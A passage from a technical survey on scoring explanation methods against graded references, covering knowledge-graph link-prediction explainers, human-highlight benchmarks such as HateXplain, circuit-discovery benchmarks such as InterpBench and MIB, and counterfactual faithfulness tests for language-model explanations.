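Here r(d) is the relevance of document d, between 0 and 1. If every r(d) is 0 or 1, the two measures are ordinary precision and recall. In the knowledge graph, the user scores serve as r(d). The generalised F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two measures.

Suppose the network predicts that Anne is Louis's grandparent, and there are two valid explanations. Users score the first, "Louis has parent Marie" and "Marie has parent Anne", at 0.9, and the second, "Anne has child Marie" and "Marie has child Louis", at 0.4. If each triple is given the score of its explanation, the four scores add up to 2.6. An explainer that returns the first explanation has a generalised precision of (0.9 + 0.9)/2 = 0.9 and a generalised recall of 1.8/2.6 = 0.69.

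| Triples returned | Generalised precision | Generalised recall | Generalised F1 | Max-Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Louis has parent Marie, Marie has parent Anne | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 1 |
| Anne has child Marie, Marie has child Louis | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 1 |
| Louis has parent Marie, Marie has child Louis | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.33 |

Binary precision would be 1 and binary recall would be 0.5 in every row. The last column shows a score that Halliwell and colleagues add, which user scores do not affect. For each valid explanation, it divides the number of shared triples by the number of distinct triples, as the overlap score in *B-cos GNNs* does with nodes, and it keeps the highest result.

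The third answer states one fact twice and doesn't mention Anne, yet its generalised F1 is higher than that of the complete explanation in the second row. Comparing each answer only with its best-matching explanation would not fix this, because half of an explanation rated 0.9 counts for 0.45, more than a whole explanation rated 0.4. Max-Jaccard is therefore needed to check the generalised measures. The formulas also treat the user scores as continuous, although such ratings may be only ordinal.

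### What the user scores changed

The team compared GNNExplainer with ExplaiNE, which measures how the predicted probability of a link changes when a neighbouring link is weakened or removed. The table gives generalised F1, then max-Jaccard.

| Relation | GNNExplainer | ExplaiNE |
|---|---|---|
| Spouse | 0.083 / 0.066 | 0.165 / 0.133 |
| Brother | 0.180 / 0.200 | 0.253 / 0.270 |
| Sister | 0.126 / 0.151 | 0.200 / 0.237 |
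| Grandparent | 0.129 / 0.102 | 0.177 / 0.145 |
| Child | 0.114 / 0.125 | 0.180 / 0.187 |
| Parent | 0.095 / 0.120 | 0.195 / 0.225 |
| All | 0.114 / 0.110 | 0.182 / 0.174 |

ExplaiNE comes first in every comparison, including on max-Jaccard, so the user scores did not change the top explainer. They had more effect on the comparison between relations. GNNExplainer's results for grandparents rank fifth of six on max-Jaccard but second on generalised F1. Part of this shift may come from how the two measures treat incomplete explanations, since one correct triple out of two counts for 0.5 under precision but 0.33 under max-Jaccard.

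The user scores also helped researchers analyze errors. Halliwell and colleagues found that the explainers tended to predict explanations with the most common user score, not the highest. Gandon, Halliwell and Lecue report in *Evaluation d'explications pour la prédiction de liens dans les graphes de connaissances* that the explainers sometimes predicted lower-scored explanations, and got even those only partly right.

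All the results are low, although the network's accuracy was 0.81. A generalised precision of 1 is impossible if no valid explanation has a user score of 1, but that doesn't explain why max-Jaccard is also low. Halliwell asks whether the explainer is at fault or whether the network has learned a poor representation of the graph. Comparison with the reference cannot settle this, because the reasoning program's rules are true of the data but the network may not use them. A follow-up paper, *Impact of Injecting Ground Truth Explanations on Relational Graph Convolutional Networks*, describes building the reference explanations into the network's training.

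Other studies of link prediction test the network directly. *Path-based Explanation for Knowledge Graph Completion* (2024) deletes the edges on the paths that an explainer selects and counts how often the predicted link falls in the ranking. This shows whether the prediction depends on those paths, but not whether a person would find them a sensible reason for it.

### Grades from many yes/no marks

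In the royal family dataset, people only choose among explanations that the rules have already shown to be valid. Photographs and ordinary text have no such rules, so people also have to decide what is relevant. Asking each person for a precise number would be difficult, but many yes/no judgements can be combined into a grade.

Mohseni and Ragan (2018), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning*, had ten people outline the most important area in each of 100 photographs. Two electrical engineers and two physicians highlighted words in articles about their own fields. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations*, extended the benchmark to 1,100 images and 400 texts, with ten online annotators for each. If nine of the ten outline a cat's face and three outline its tail, the face gets a relevance of 0.9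 and the tail 0.3. For images, the team discards everything outside the object's exact outline. This corrects for imprecise drawing, but it also prevents the background from ever counting as relevant.

The instructions changed between the two versions. In 2018, annotators could mark the part they would need to recognise the object, which is in effect an imagined removal test. In 2021, they marked what they found most representative. The two instructions can lead to different markings when evidence is redundant, as in an article with twenty words about circuits.

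*HateXplain* (Mathew, Saha and colleagues, 2020) covers 20,148 posts from Twitter and Gab. Three annotators classified each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and the majority decided its class. For hateful and offensive posts, two or three annotators highlighted the words that justified the class. They highlighted about 5.5 words per post, while the average post in the whole dataset has 23.4 words.

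To combine the highlights, the team writes each annotator's marks as a list of ones and zeros and averages the lists. A word that two of three annotators marked gets 0.67. The values then go through a softmax function, which makes them add up to 1:

gⱼ = exp(aⱼ/τ) / Σₖ exp(aₖ/τ)

Here aⱼ is the average for word j, and τ is the temperature, which controls how strongly the result concentrates on the marked words. For a post of four words with averages (1, 0.67, 0, 0), a temperature of 1 gives (0.41, 0.29, 0.15, 0.15), while a temperature of 0.2 gives (0.83, 0.16, 0.01, 0.01). The first word is 1.4 times as important as the second at τ = 1 and 5.3 times as important at τ = 0.2. At τ = 1, words that nobody marked still get almost a third of the total.

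Mathew and colleagues tuned τ on held-out data and chose their settings by how well the model classified posts. The order of these grades therefore comes from the annotators, but their sizes partly reflect what helped the classifier. The team used the grades to train networks but not to compare explainers, because it scored explanations with overlap, F1 and the area under the precision–recall curve, which all need yes/no labels.

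### What two out of three annotators can tell us

A value of 0.67 means that two of three annotators marked a word. It is a very rough estimate of the share of all possible annotators who would mark it. If that share is 50%, exactly two of three will mark the word 37.5% of the time. If it is 90%, this will still happen 24% of the time. The standard error is 0.27 for a share of two thirds with three annotators, and about 0.14 for a share of 0.7 with ten.

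Even a precise share of annotators who mark a word would not measure how important they think it is. Suppose all three annotators consider an insult mildly relevant and mark it. Two also mark a threat later in the post, which they consider decisive, but the third reads it as a joke and leaves it unmarked. The insult gets 1 and the threat 0.67, although most annotators consider the threat more important. Asking each person for a grade, as Halliwell and colleagues did, avoids this problem, but averaging the grades can hide disagreement. An average of 0.5 could mean that everyone gave the explanation a middling grade or that half gave it a high grade and half a low one.

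It would help to know how far the annotators agreed on what was relevant, but Mathew and colleagues give no figure for HateXplain's highlights, and Mohseni and colleagues report no agreement coefficient for their masks. Mathew and colleagues do report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, and point out that this is much higher than in other hate speech datasets, but they report it with the class labels. In both benchmarks, grades between 0 and 1 arise only when annotators disagree. A word may have such a grade because it is moderately important, because the instructions were unclear or because one annotator was careless.

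The class labels are another source of error, because annotators highlighted words to justify a class. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that its model disagreed with the label on 597 of 1,922 test posts. Two specialists reviewed those posts and judged the original label problematic in 335 of them, or 17% of the whole test sample. Because they reviewed only the disagreements, they could have missed faulty labels that the model had reproduced. If a hateful post is wrongly labelled normal, it has no highlights, and Mathew and colleagues give every word the same value.

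Publishing each annotator's marks along with the average would at least let others study the disagreement. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, describe a well-known dataset that lost similar detail by labelling mushrooms of unknown edibility as poisonous without recording which ones they were.

### Convincing people or describing the model

These grades may not reflect what the model uses. If a classifier reacts to a word that no annotator marked, a correct explanation will score lower for including that word. *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (2018) cites evidence that models that answer questions about images do not seem to attend to the same regions as people.

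HateXplain measures both an explanation's agreement with the highlights, which it calls plausibility, and its accuracy about the model's reasoning, which it calls faithfulness. It tests faithfulness in two ways. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability after removing the five words with the highest attributions, so a larger drop is better. Sufficiency is the drop when only those five words remain, so a smaller drop is better. The table compares two explanations of the same network, which Mathew and colleagues had trained to match the human grades. One of them, attention, is the set of weights that the network places on the words.

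| Explanation | Precision–recall area against highlights | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.841 | 0.281 | 0.039 |
| LIME | 0.685 | 0.343 | −0.075 |

Attention agrees better with people, but LIME does better on both tests of the model. Both rows use the same network and predictions, so a difference between models can't explain the results. The attention weights were trained to match the highlights, which probably explains much of their lead in the first column. The usual doubt about removal tests also applies.

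Such training doesn't always make attention more plausible. On BERT, a larger pretrained language model, it lowered the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.778 to 0.626, even though classification improved slightly.

Human grades are still the right reference if the goal is explanations that people find convincing. A moderator who tells someone why their post was removed needs to point to words that others would accept as a reason, and a family tree is easier to follow through parents than through a roundabout chain of relatives. Mohseni and colleagues have this goal in mind. They state that their benchmark does not measure fidelity to the model, and they assume that the explanations they test are already faithful.

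They also checked whether graded masks predict what people think of an explanation better than binary ones. Two hundred online participants rated explanations of a network's predictions on 100 photographs of cats and dogs. The ratings correlated at 0.428 with scores based on the graded masks and at 0.268 with scores based on the objects' plain outlines. The published p-values look wrong, since the weaker correlation has the smaller one. The direction of the result still makes sense, because people care more about an animal's face than its flank, and an outline treats them equally.

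A correlation of 0.428 still leaves more than 80% of the variation in ratings unexplained. Some of this variation comes from the raters, who criticized explanations more for missing part of the object than for including background. They also rated LIME's blocky maps differently from the smooth maps of Grad-CAM, another explainer, in a way the mask scores did not capture. If explanations are meant to persuade, direct ratings measure this better than masks do, but they require a new survey for each new explainer, while masks can be reused.

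A convincing explanation can also do harm if it is unfaithful. Mohseni and colleagues cite one study in which misleading explanations significantly increased users' trust, and another in which explanations that misdescribed the model led people to accept wrong predictions. An explainer that highlighted whatever annotators usually mark could do very well against human grades without using the model.

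## Language models: circuit edges and words cited in explanations

To find out what a language model uses, rather than what people find convincing, researchers usually change something, such as a component inside the network or a word in the prompt, and observe the output. They can record just whether the answer changed, or also measure how much the model's output shifted.

### Networks that contain a known circuit

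A transformer, the usual kind of language model, can be represented as a graph whose nodes are attention heads, which move information between words, and MLPs, which process the information at each word. An edge runs from one node to a later node that uses its output. A circuit is the set of nodes and edges that carries out a particular task. In one much-studied task, indirect object identification (IOI), the model must continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

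*Tracr* (2023) introduces a compiler that turns a readable program into the weights of a transformer. The program determines the circuit, much as the designers' rules do in the hand-built graph networks. But compiled networks are unlike trained ones, and most of their weights are zero. For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) therefore train 86 networks to contain a known circuit while being more natural than compiled ones. Of these, 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified circuit for IOI.

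The training relies on swaps, in which the team runs the network on one input but gives one component the activity it had on another. If the component stands for a step of the program, the network's output should match the program's output after the same swap. If the component has no counterpart in the program, the network's output should stay the same.

The team extended an earlier method by adding the rule about components without a counterpart. Suppose the program computes 3x + 2, and the network has one component that computes this and two spare ones that add x and −x. All its outputs are right, and swapping the first component also gives the right result. But if the component that adds x gets its activity from another input s, the output becomes 3x + 2 + s − x. The spare components therefore affect the output, and the added rule penalises this. The team trained its 16 main networks until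 they passed both checks on every validation example.

Each edge then has a binary label, either in or out of the circuit. Gupta and colleagues also measure the share of outputs that change when they swap a component, but they use this share to check the circuits, not as a graded label.

Even the binary label depends on how a component is removed. When the team replaced a component's activity with its average, only components in the circuit had an effect. When they set the activity to zero, components outside the circuit also had an effect. They acknowledge that the circuits may not be entirely true, but add that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable. A likely reason for the difference is that the training lets a component outside the circuit add the same constant on every input, which zeroing removes.

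### Patching as a graded reference

The swap is also known as activation patching. It works on any trained model, and it gives a number. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, define the effect of a component n as

I(n) = L(clean prompt, with n's activity taken from the other prompt) − L(clean prompt)

where L measures the behaviour of interest, here the negative logarithm of the probability of the right next word. One of their prompt pairs asks for the country of Barcelona and the country of Beijing. If giving one neuron its Beijing activity lowers the probability of "Spain" from 0.9 to 0.3, the effect is log(0.9/0.3) = 1.10. The reference value is the size of this effect without its sign, and with several prompt pairs the team averages the effects first.

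This is a removal effect with the Beijing prompt as the baseline. A neuron that only detects that a country must come next responds the same way to both prompts, so its score is 0, even if the model could not answer without it.

Patching every component is expensive because each needs its own run of the model. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), the model Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neurons to patch, counting each neuron once per token. A faster method, attribution patching or AtP, estimates the effect from the gradient:

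estimate = (activity on the other prompt − activity on the clean prompt) · gradient of L

AtP takes two forward runs and one backward run for all components together. The team checked the estimates with exact patching and found two ways in which AtP misses important components.

One cause is saturation. An attention head gives each word a weight, which flattens out near 0 and 1. If only one word's score z changes, its weight is σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose z is 6 on the clean prompt and −2 on the other. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. But the slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the gradient estimate of the change is −8 · 0.0025 = −0.02.

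The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later components. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10. A 10% error in the indirect effect turns −0.90 into −0.99, and the estimated total falls to 0.01.

The corrected method, AtP∗, recomputes the attention weights exactly and uses the gradient only for the steps after them. To prevent cancellation, it repeats the estimate while blocking the gradient through one layer at a time, then averages the absolute values of the results.

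Kramár and colleagues compared the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. For each method, they checked components in the order of its estimates and counted the runs needed to find those with the largest true effects. AtP needed fewer runs than all the alternatives they tried, and AtP∗ found important components that AtP had missed. This comparison needs a graded reference because in-or-out labels don't rank the components, but it uses only the order of the effects.

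### Components that back each other up

Like other removal effects, exact patching underrates redundant parts. If two heads both supply the name "Mary" and either is enough, each gets a score of 0, whereas their Shapley values would be 1/2 each.

Later components can also compensate for a change. For two of the neurons that AtP had badly underestimated, Kramár and colleagues found direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as the total effects. In both cases, the rest of the network must have offset most or all of the direct effect. These two neurons are extreme cases, since the median ratio among neurons with a direct effect was 0.77.

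One alternative to AtP patches random sets of components and compares the average effect of sets that include a component with that of sets that don't. Suppose each of the two redundant heads enters the set with probability p. A set that includes the first head changes the answer only if it also includes the second, so the first head gets a score of p. The team regards this as a bias, because the exact effect of patching one head alone is 0. The bias is small when p is small, but at p = 1/2 each head gets 1/2, its Shapley value.

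### Scoring circuits of many sizes

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, patch many edges at once. Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark uses IOI, arithmetic and two sets of multiple-choice questions, with four pretrained models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Each method ranks the edges. The benchmark keeps the top fraction k, patches all the others and calculates the circuit's faithfulness:

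f = (m(circuit) − m(empty)) / (m(full model) − m(empty))

Here m is the difference between the scores of the two competing answers, and "empty" means every edge is patched. If m is 4 for the full model, −1 for the empty circuit and 3 for the circuit, then f = (3 + 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.8.

The team repeats this for ten sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them, and computes two areas:

CPR = ∫ f dk

CMD = ∫ |1 − f| dk

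CPR is higher for circuits that do the task well. CMD is 0 if the circuit behaves exactly like the model, including any parts that push against the right answer. For CPR, the team builds circuits from the edges with the highest signed scores, and for CMD, from those with the largest absolute scores. For IOI on Gemma-2 2B, one method had a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. Its helpful edges alone favoured the right answer about three times as strongly as the full model did, while its strongest edges of either sign reproduced the model closely.

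Neither area requires labels for individual edges. To get such labels, the team also trained a small network with a known IOI circuit, following the InterpBench method, and computed AUROC over its edges. The table shows these results next to CMD for IOI on two pretrained models. EAP is attribution patching applied to edges, and EAP-IG averages the gradient over several steps between the two prompts, as in Integrated Gradients. "Other prompt" and "average" refer to the activity that replaces the clean activity.

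| Method | AUROC, known edges | CMD, GPT-2 small | CMD, Qwen-2.5 0.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP, other prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP, average | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP-IG, steps at the input | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| EAP-IG, steps in each layer | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Exact patching, the standard by which Kramár and colleagues judge AtP, comes last against the known edges. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this is because they ran it on fewer examples, since it is slow, and because effects measured one edge at a time may not predict the effect of patching many together. These reasons could explain a low score, but they less easily explain one below chance. Reversing the order of the scores would raise the AUROC from 0.28 to 0.72, about the level of EAP, so the sign of the effects may have played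 a part. The AUROC column also comes from one small network, on which even random scores were 0.06 away from the expected 0.5.

The two versions of EAP rank differently when judged by labels and by behaviour. The version that uses averages has the better AUROC but a much worse CMD on GPT-2 small. The team expected the worse CMD because the evaluation itself patches with activations from the other prompt. As with the removal-based labels for birds and tables, a method scores better if it removes things in the same way as the reference.

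CMD is also insensitive to differences between small circuits. The integral gives each percentage point of edges equal weight, so circuits with fewer than 10% of the edges determine only a tenth of it. If one method needs 0.1% of the edges to reach f = 1 and another still has f = 0 at 5% and reaches 1 at 10%, their CMDs differ by less than 0.08. A method whose circuits have f = 0 until they include every edge gets a CMD of 0.75, almost exactly what random scores get on GPT-2 small.

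Rankings on known circuits vary too. On the 16 networks of Gupta and colleagues, plain EAP did poorly, while ACDC, which tests edges by intervening on them, did about as well as EAP-IG. They found that the gradients in these networks were very small, possibly because the networks were trained to perfect scores. A method that relies on gradients may therefore fail here mainly because of how the labels were made, and may not fail in the same way on ordinary models.

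*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports good results on MIB from combining several methods and from filtering out components with unstable effects. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on InterpBench to test a different skill, explaining what each component of a circuit does. A method can locate an edge and assign it the right value without explaining this.

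### Whether an explanation mentions the decisive word

Language models can also explain their answers in ordinary sentences. Such an explanation gives no number for each word of the input, but one can check which words it mentions. Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, insert a few words W into an input x to get a new input x′, and apply this rule:

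if f(x′) ≠ f(x) and no word of W appears in the explanation of f(x′), the explanation is unfaithful

In one example, the model has to say whether the sentence "A tall person in a suit" follows from a description of a musician in a black suit. It answers "neutral", meaning that the description doesn't show whether the sentence is true. When the team adds "blue" before "suit", the answer changes to "contradiction", but the model explains that a man is not a tall person and doesn't mention the word "blue".

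The team tested four types of model, all based on the language model T5-base, on three datasets. For one model type on e-SNLI, the dataset of such sentence pairs, a trained editor found an insertion that changed the answer in 49.6% of cases. The explanation left out the inserted words in 52.7% of those cases, so the test exposed 26.2% of all explanations as unfaithful. Combining the editor with randomly inserted adjectives and adverbs raised the total to between 31% and 59%, depending on the model and dataset.

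These percentages depend partly on the method used to search for words to insert. For another model on e-SNLI, the total was 20.4% with random words, 27.4% with the editor and 37.0% with both. An unfaithful explanation may therefore pass because the search missed the word that would have exposed it. The team also acknowledges that an insertion could change the answer by shifting the model's attention to another part of the sentence, though they expect this to be rare.

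The test has a clear advantage over labels for whole inputs because the two inputs differ only in the insertion. There is no credit to divide, so the insertion's removal effect equals its Shapley value. The original sentence is also a natural baseline.

### From a flip to a shift in probability

*On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (2023) distinguishes tests that return a yes/no verdict from tests that return a degree. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, give a good reason to prefer a degree. An insertion that moves a probability from 49% to 51% can flip the answer, while one that moves it from 1% to 49% may not, although its effect is 24 times as large. They also note that a model can always pass the flip test by repeating the whole input as its explanation.

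They measure the effect of an insertion by the total variation distance between the probabilities before (P) and after (Q):

TVD = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|, summed over the possible answers y

Their score, the correlational counterfactual test (CCT), is the Pearson correlation between TVD and whether the explanation mentions the insertion (1 or 0). This equals

CCT = (mean TVD if mentioned − mean TVD if not) / (standard deviation of TVD) · √(q(1 − q))

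where q is the share of insertions that the explanations mention. Take a model with two possible answers and four insertions:

| Insertion | Probability of the first answer, before → after | TVD | Flip? | Mentioned? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 → 0.49 | 0.02 | yes | no |
| 2 | 0.99 → 0.51 | 0.48 | no | yes |
| 3 | 0.90 → 0.10 | 0.80 | yes | yes |
| 4 | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0 | no | no |

In the flip test, one of the two flips went unmentioned, a failure rate of 50%. The mean TVD is 0.64 for the mentioned insertions and 0.01 for the others, and the standard deviation is 0.335. CCT is therefore 0.63/0.335 · 0.5 = 0.94. No other choice of mentions would give a higher score. It can't reach 1 because the effects have four different sizes and a mention is binary.

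The team tested Llama 2 models with insertions of random adjectives and adverbs, leaving out those that made the least sense. The table shows results for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, when it answered before explaining.

| Dataset | Flips without a mention | CCT |
|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 29.3% | 0.411 |
| ECQA (common-sense questions) | 24.1% | 0.083 |
| ComVE (which of two sentences defies common sense) | 70.0% | 0.172 |

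ECQA looks best on the flip test and worst on CCT. Siegel and colleagues explain that ECQA explanations tend to be long and repeat much of the question, so they mention most insertions, whether or not those insertions mattered.

### Flips again, with a correlation

Unlike the flip test, CCT measures the size of a word's effect and penalises explanations for mentioning words that had little effect. In *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) separate these two changes with phi-CCT, a score that correlates mentions with flips instead of with TVD. Across 75 models and many prompts, phi-CCT explained 92% of the variance in CCT, while the original flip test explained 9%.

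Most of the improvement therefore came from counting unnecessary mentions, which yes/no labels allow too. This is the best evidence in either case study that a graded reference can add little. Grades can still matter, as in the four-insertion example, where phi-CCT is 0 and CCT is 0.94. But that example has an effect of 0.48 without a flip, and random insertions rarely have such intermediate effects. Most barely move the probabilities, so a graded label has little to distinguish.

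Rare flips cause another problem for both correlations. With Qwen 2.5 72B on ComVE, only 1.4% of insertions changed the answer. Suppose a concise explanation mentions 50% of the insertions that flip the answer and 10% of the others, while a comprehensive one mentions 90% and 50%. If half of all insertions caused a flip, phi-CCT would be 0.44 for both styles. At 1.4%, it is 0.15 for the concise style and 0.09 for the comprehensive one. Whether concise explanations score higher therefore depends on which words the researchers insert, since these affect how often the answer flips.

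To avoid this, Siegel and colleagues ask each model for explanations of five different lengths. For each length, they plot the share of decisive insertions that the explanations mention against the share of other insertions that they mention. F-AUROC is the area under the outer boundary of these points. It ranges from 0.5 to 1 and doesn't depend on how common flips are. The two styles in the example would together give 0.78. F-AUROC needs only the text of the answers, so it also works for commercial models whose probabilities aren't available.

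Tests based on flips remain in use. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) has a model answer a question from an explanation alone, edit the explanation to change the answer, and answer again. The prompts ask for a single answer, so the test does not record smaller shifts in probability. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) adapts both the flip test and CCT to models that take images. Its flip test score is 1 minus the share of all examples with an unmentioned flip, so the score can be near 1 when flips are rare. If 1.4% of changes caused a flip, a model that never mentioned any changes would score 0.986. The paper therefore also reports how often explanations mention the change when the answer flips.

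In the 2025 results, all the scores rose with a model's accuracy on the tasks, and larger models within each family had a higher F-AUROC. Large models still fail individual cases badly. When the team inserted "greyish" before "building" in one description, Qwen 2.5 72B's answer on whether a man was outdoors changed from "neutral" (99.8% probability) to "entailment" (93.8%). Its explanation mentioned that he was sweeping the ground, but not the word "greyish".

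Siegel and colleagues warn against assuming that the trend holds for models whose real reasons people would not accept. On common-sense questions, people would probably accept an accurate model's real reasons, so an explanation can usually be both convincing and faithful. Siegel and colleagues propose tests in which a model can reach full accuracy only by using information it has been told to ignore.
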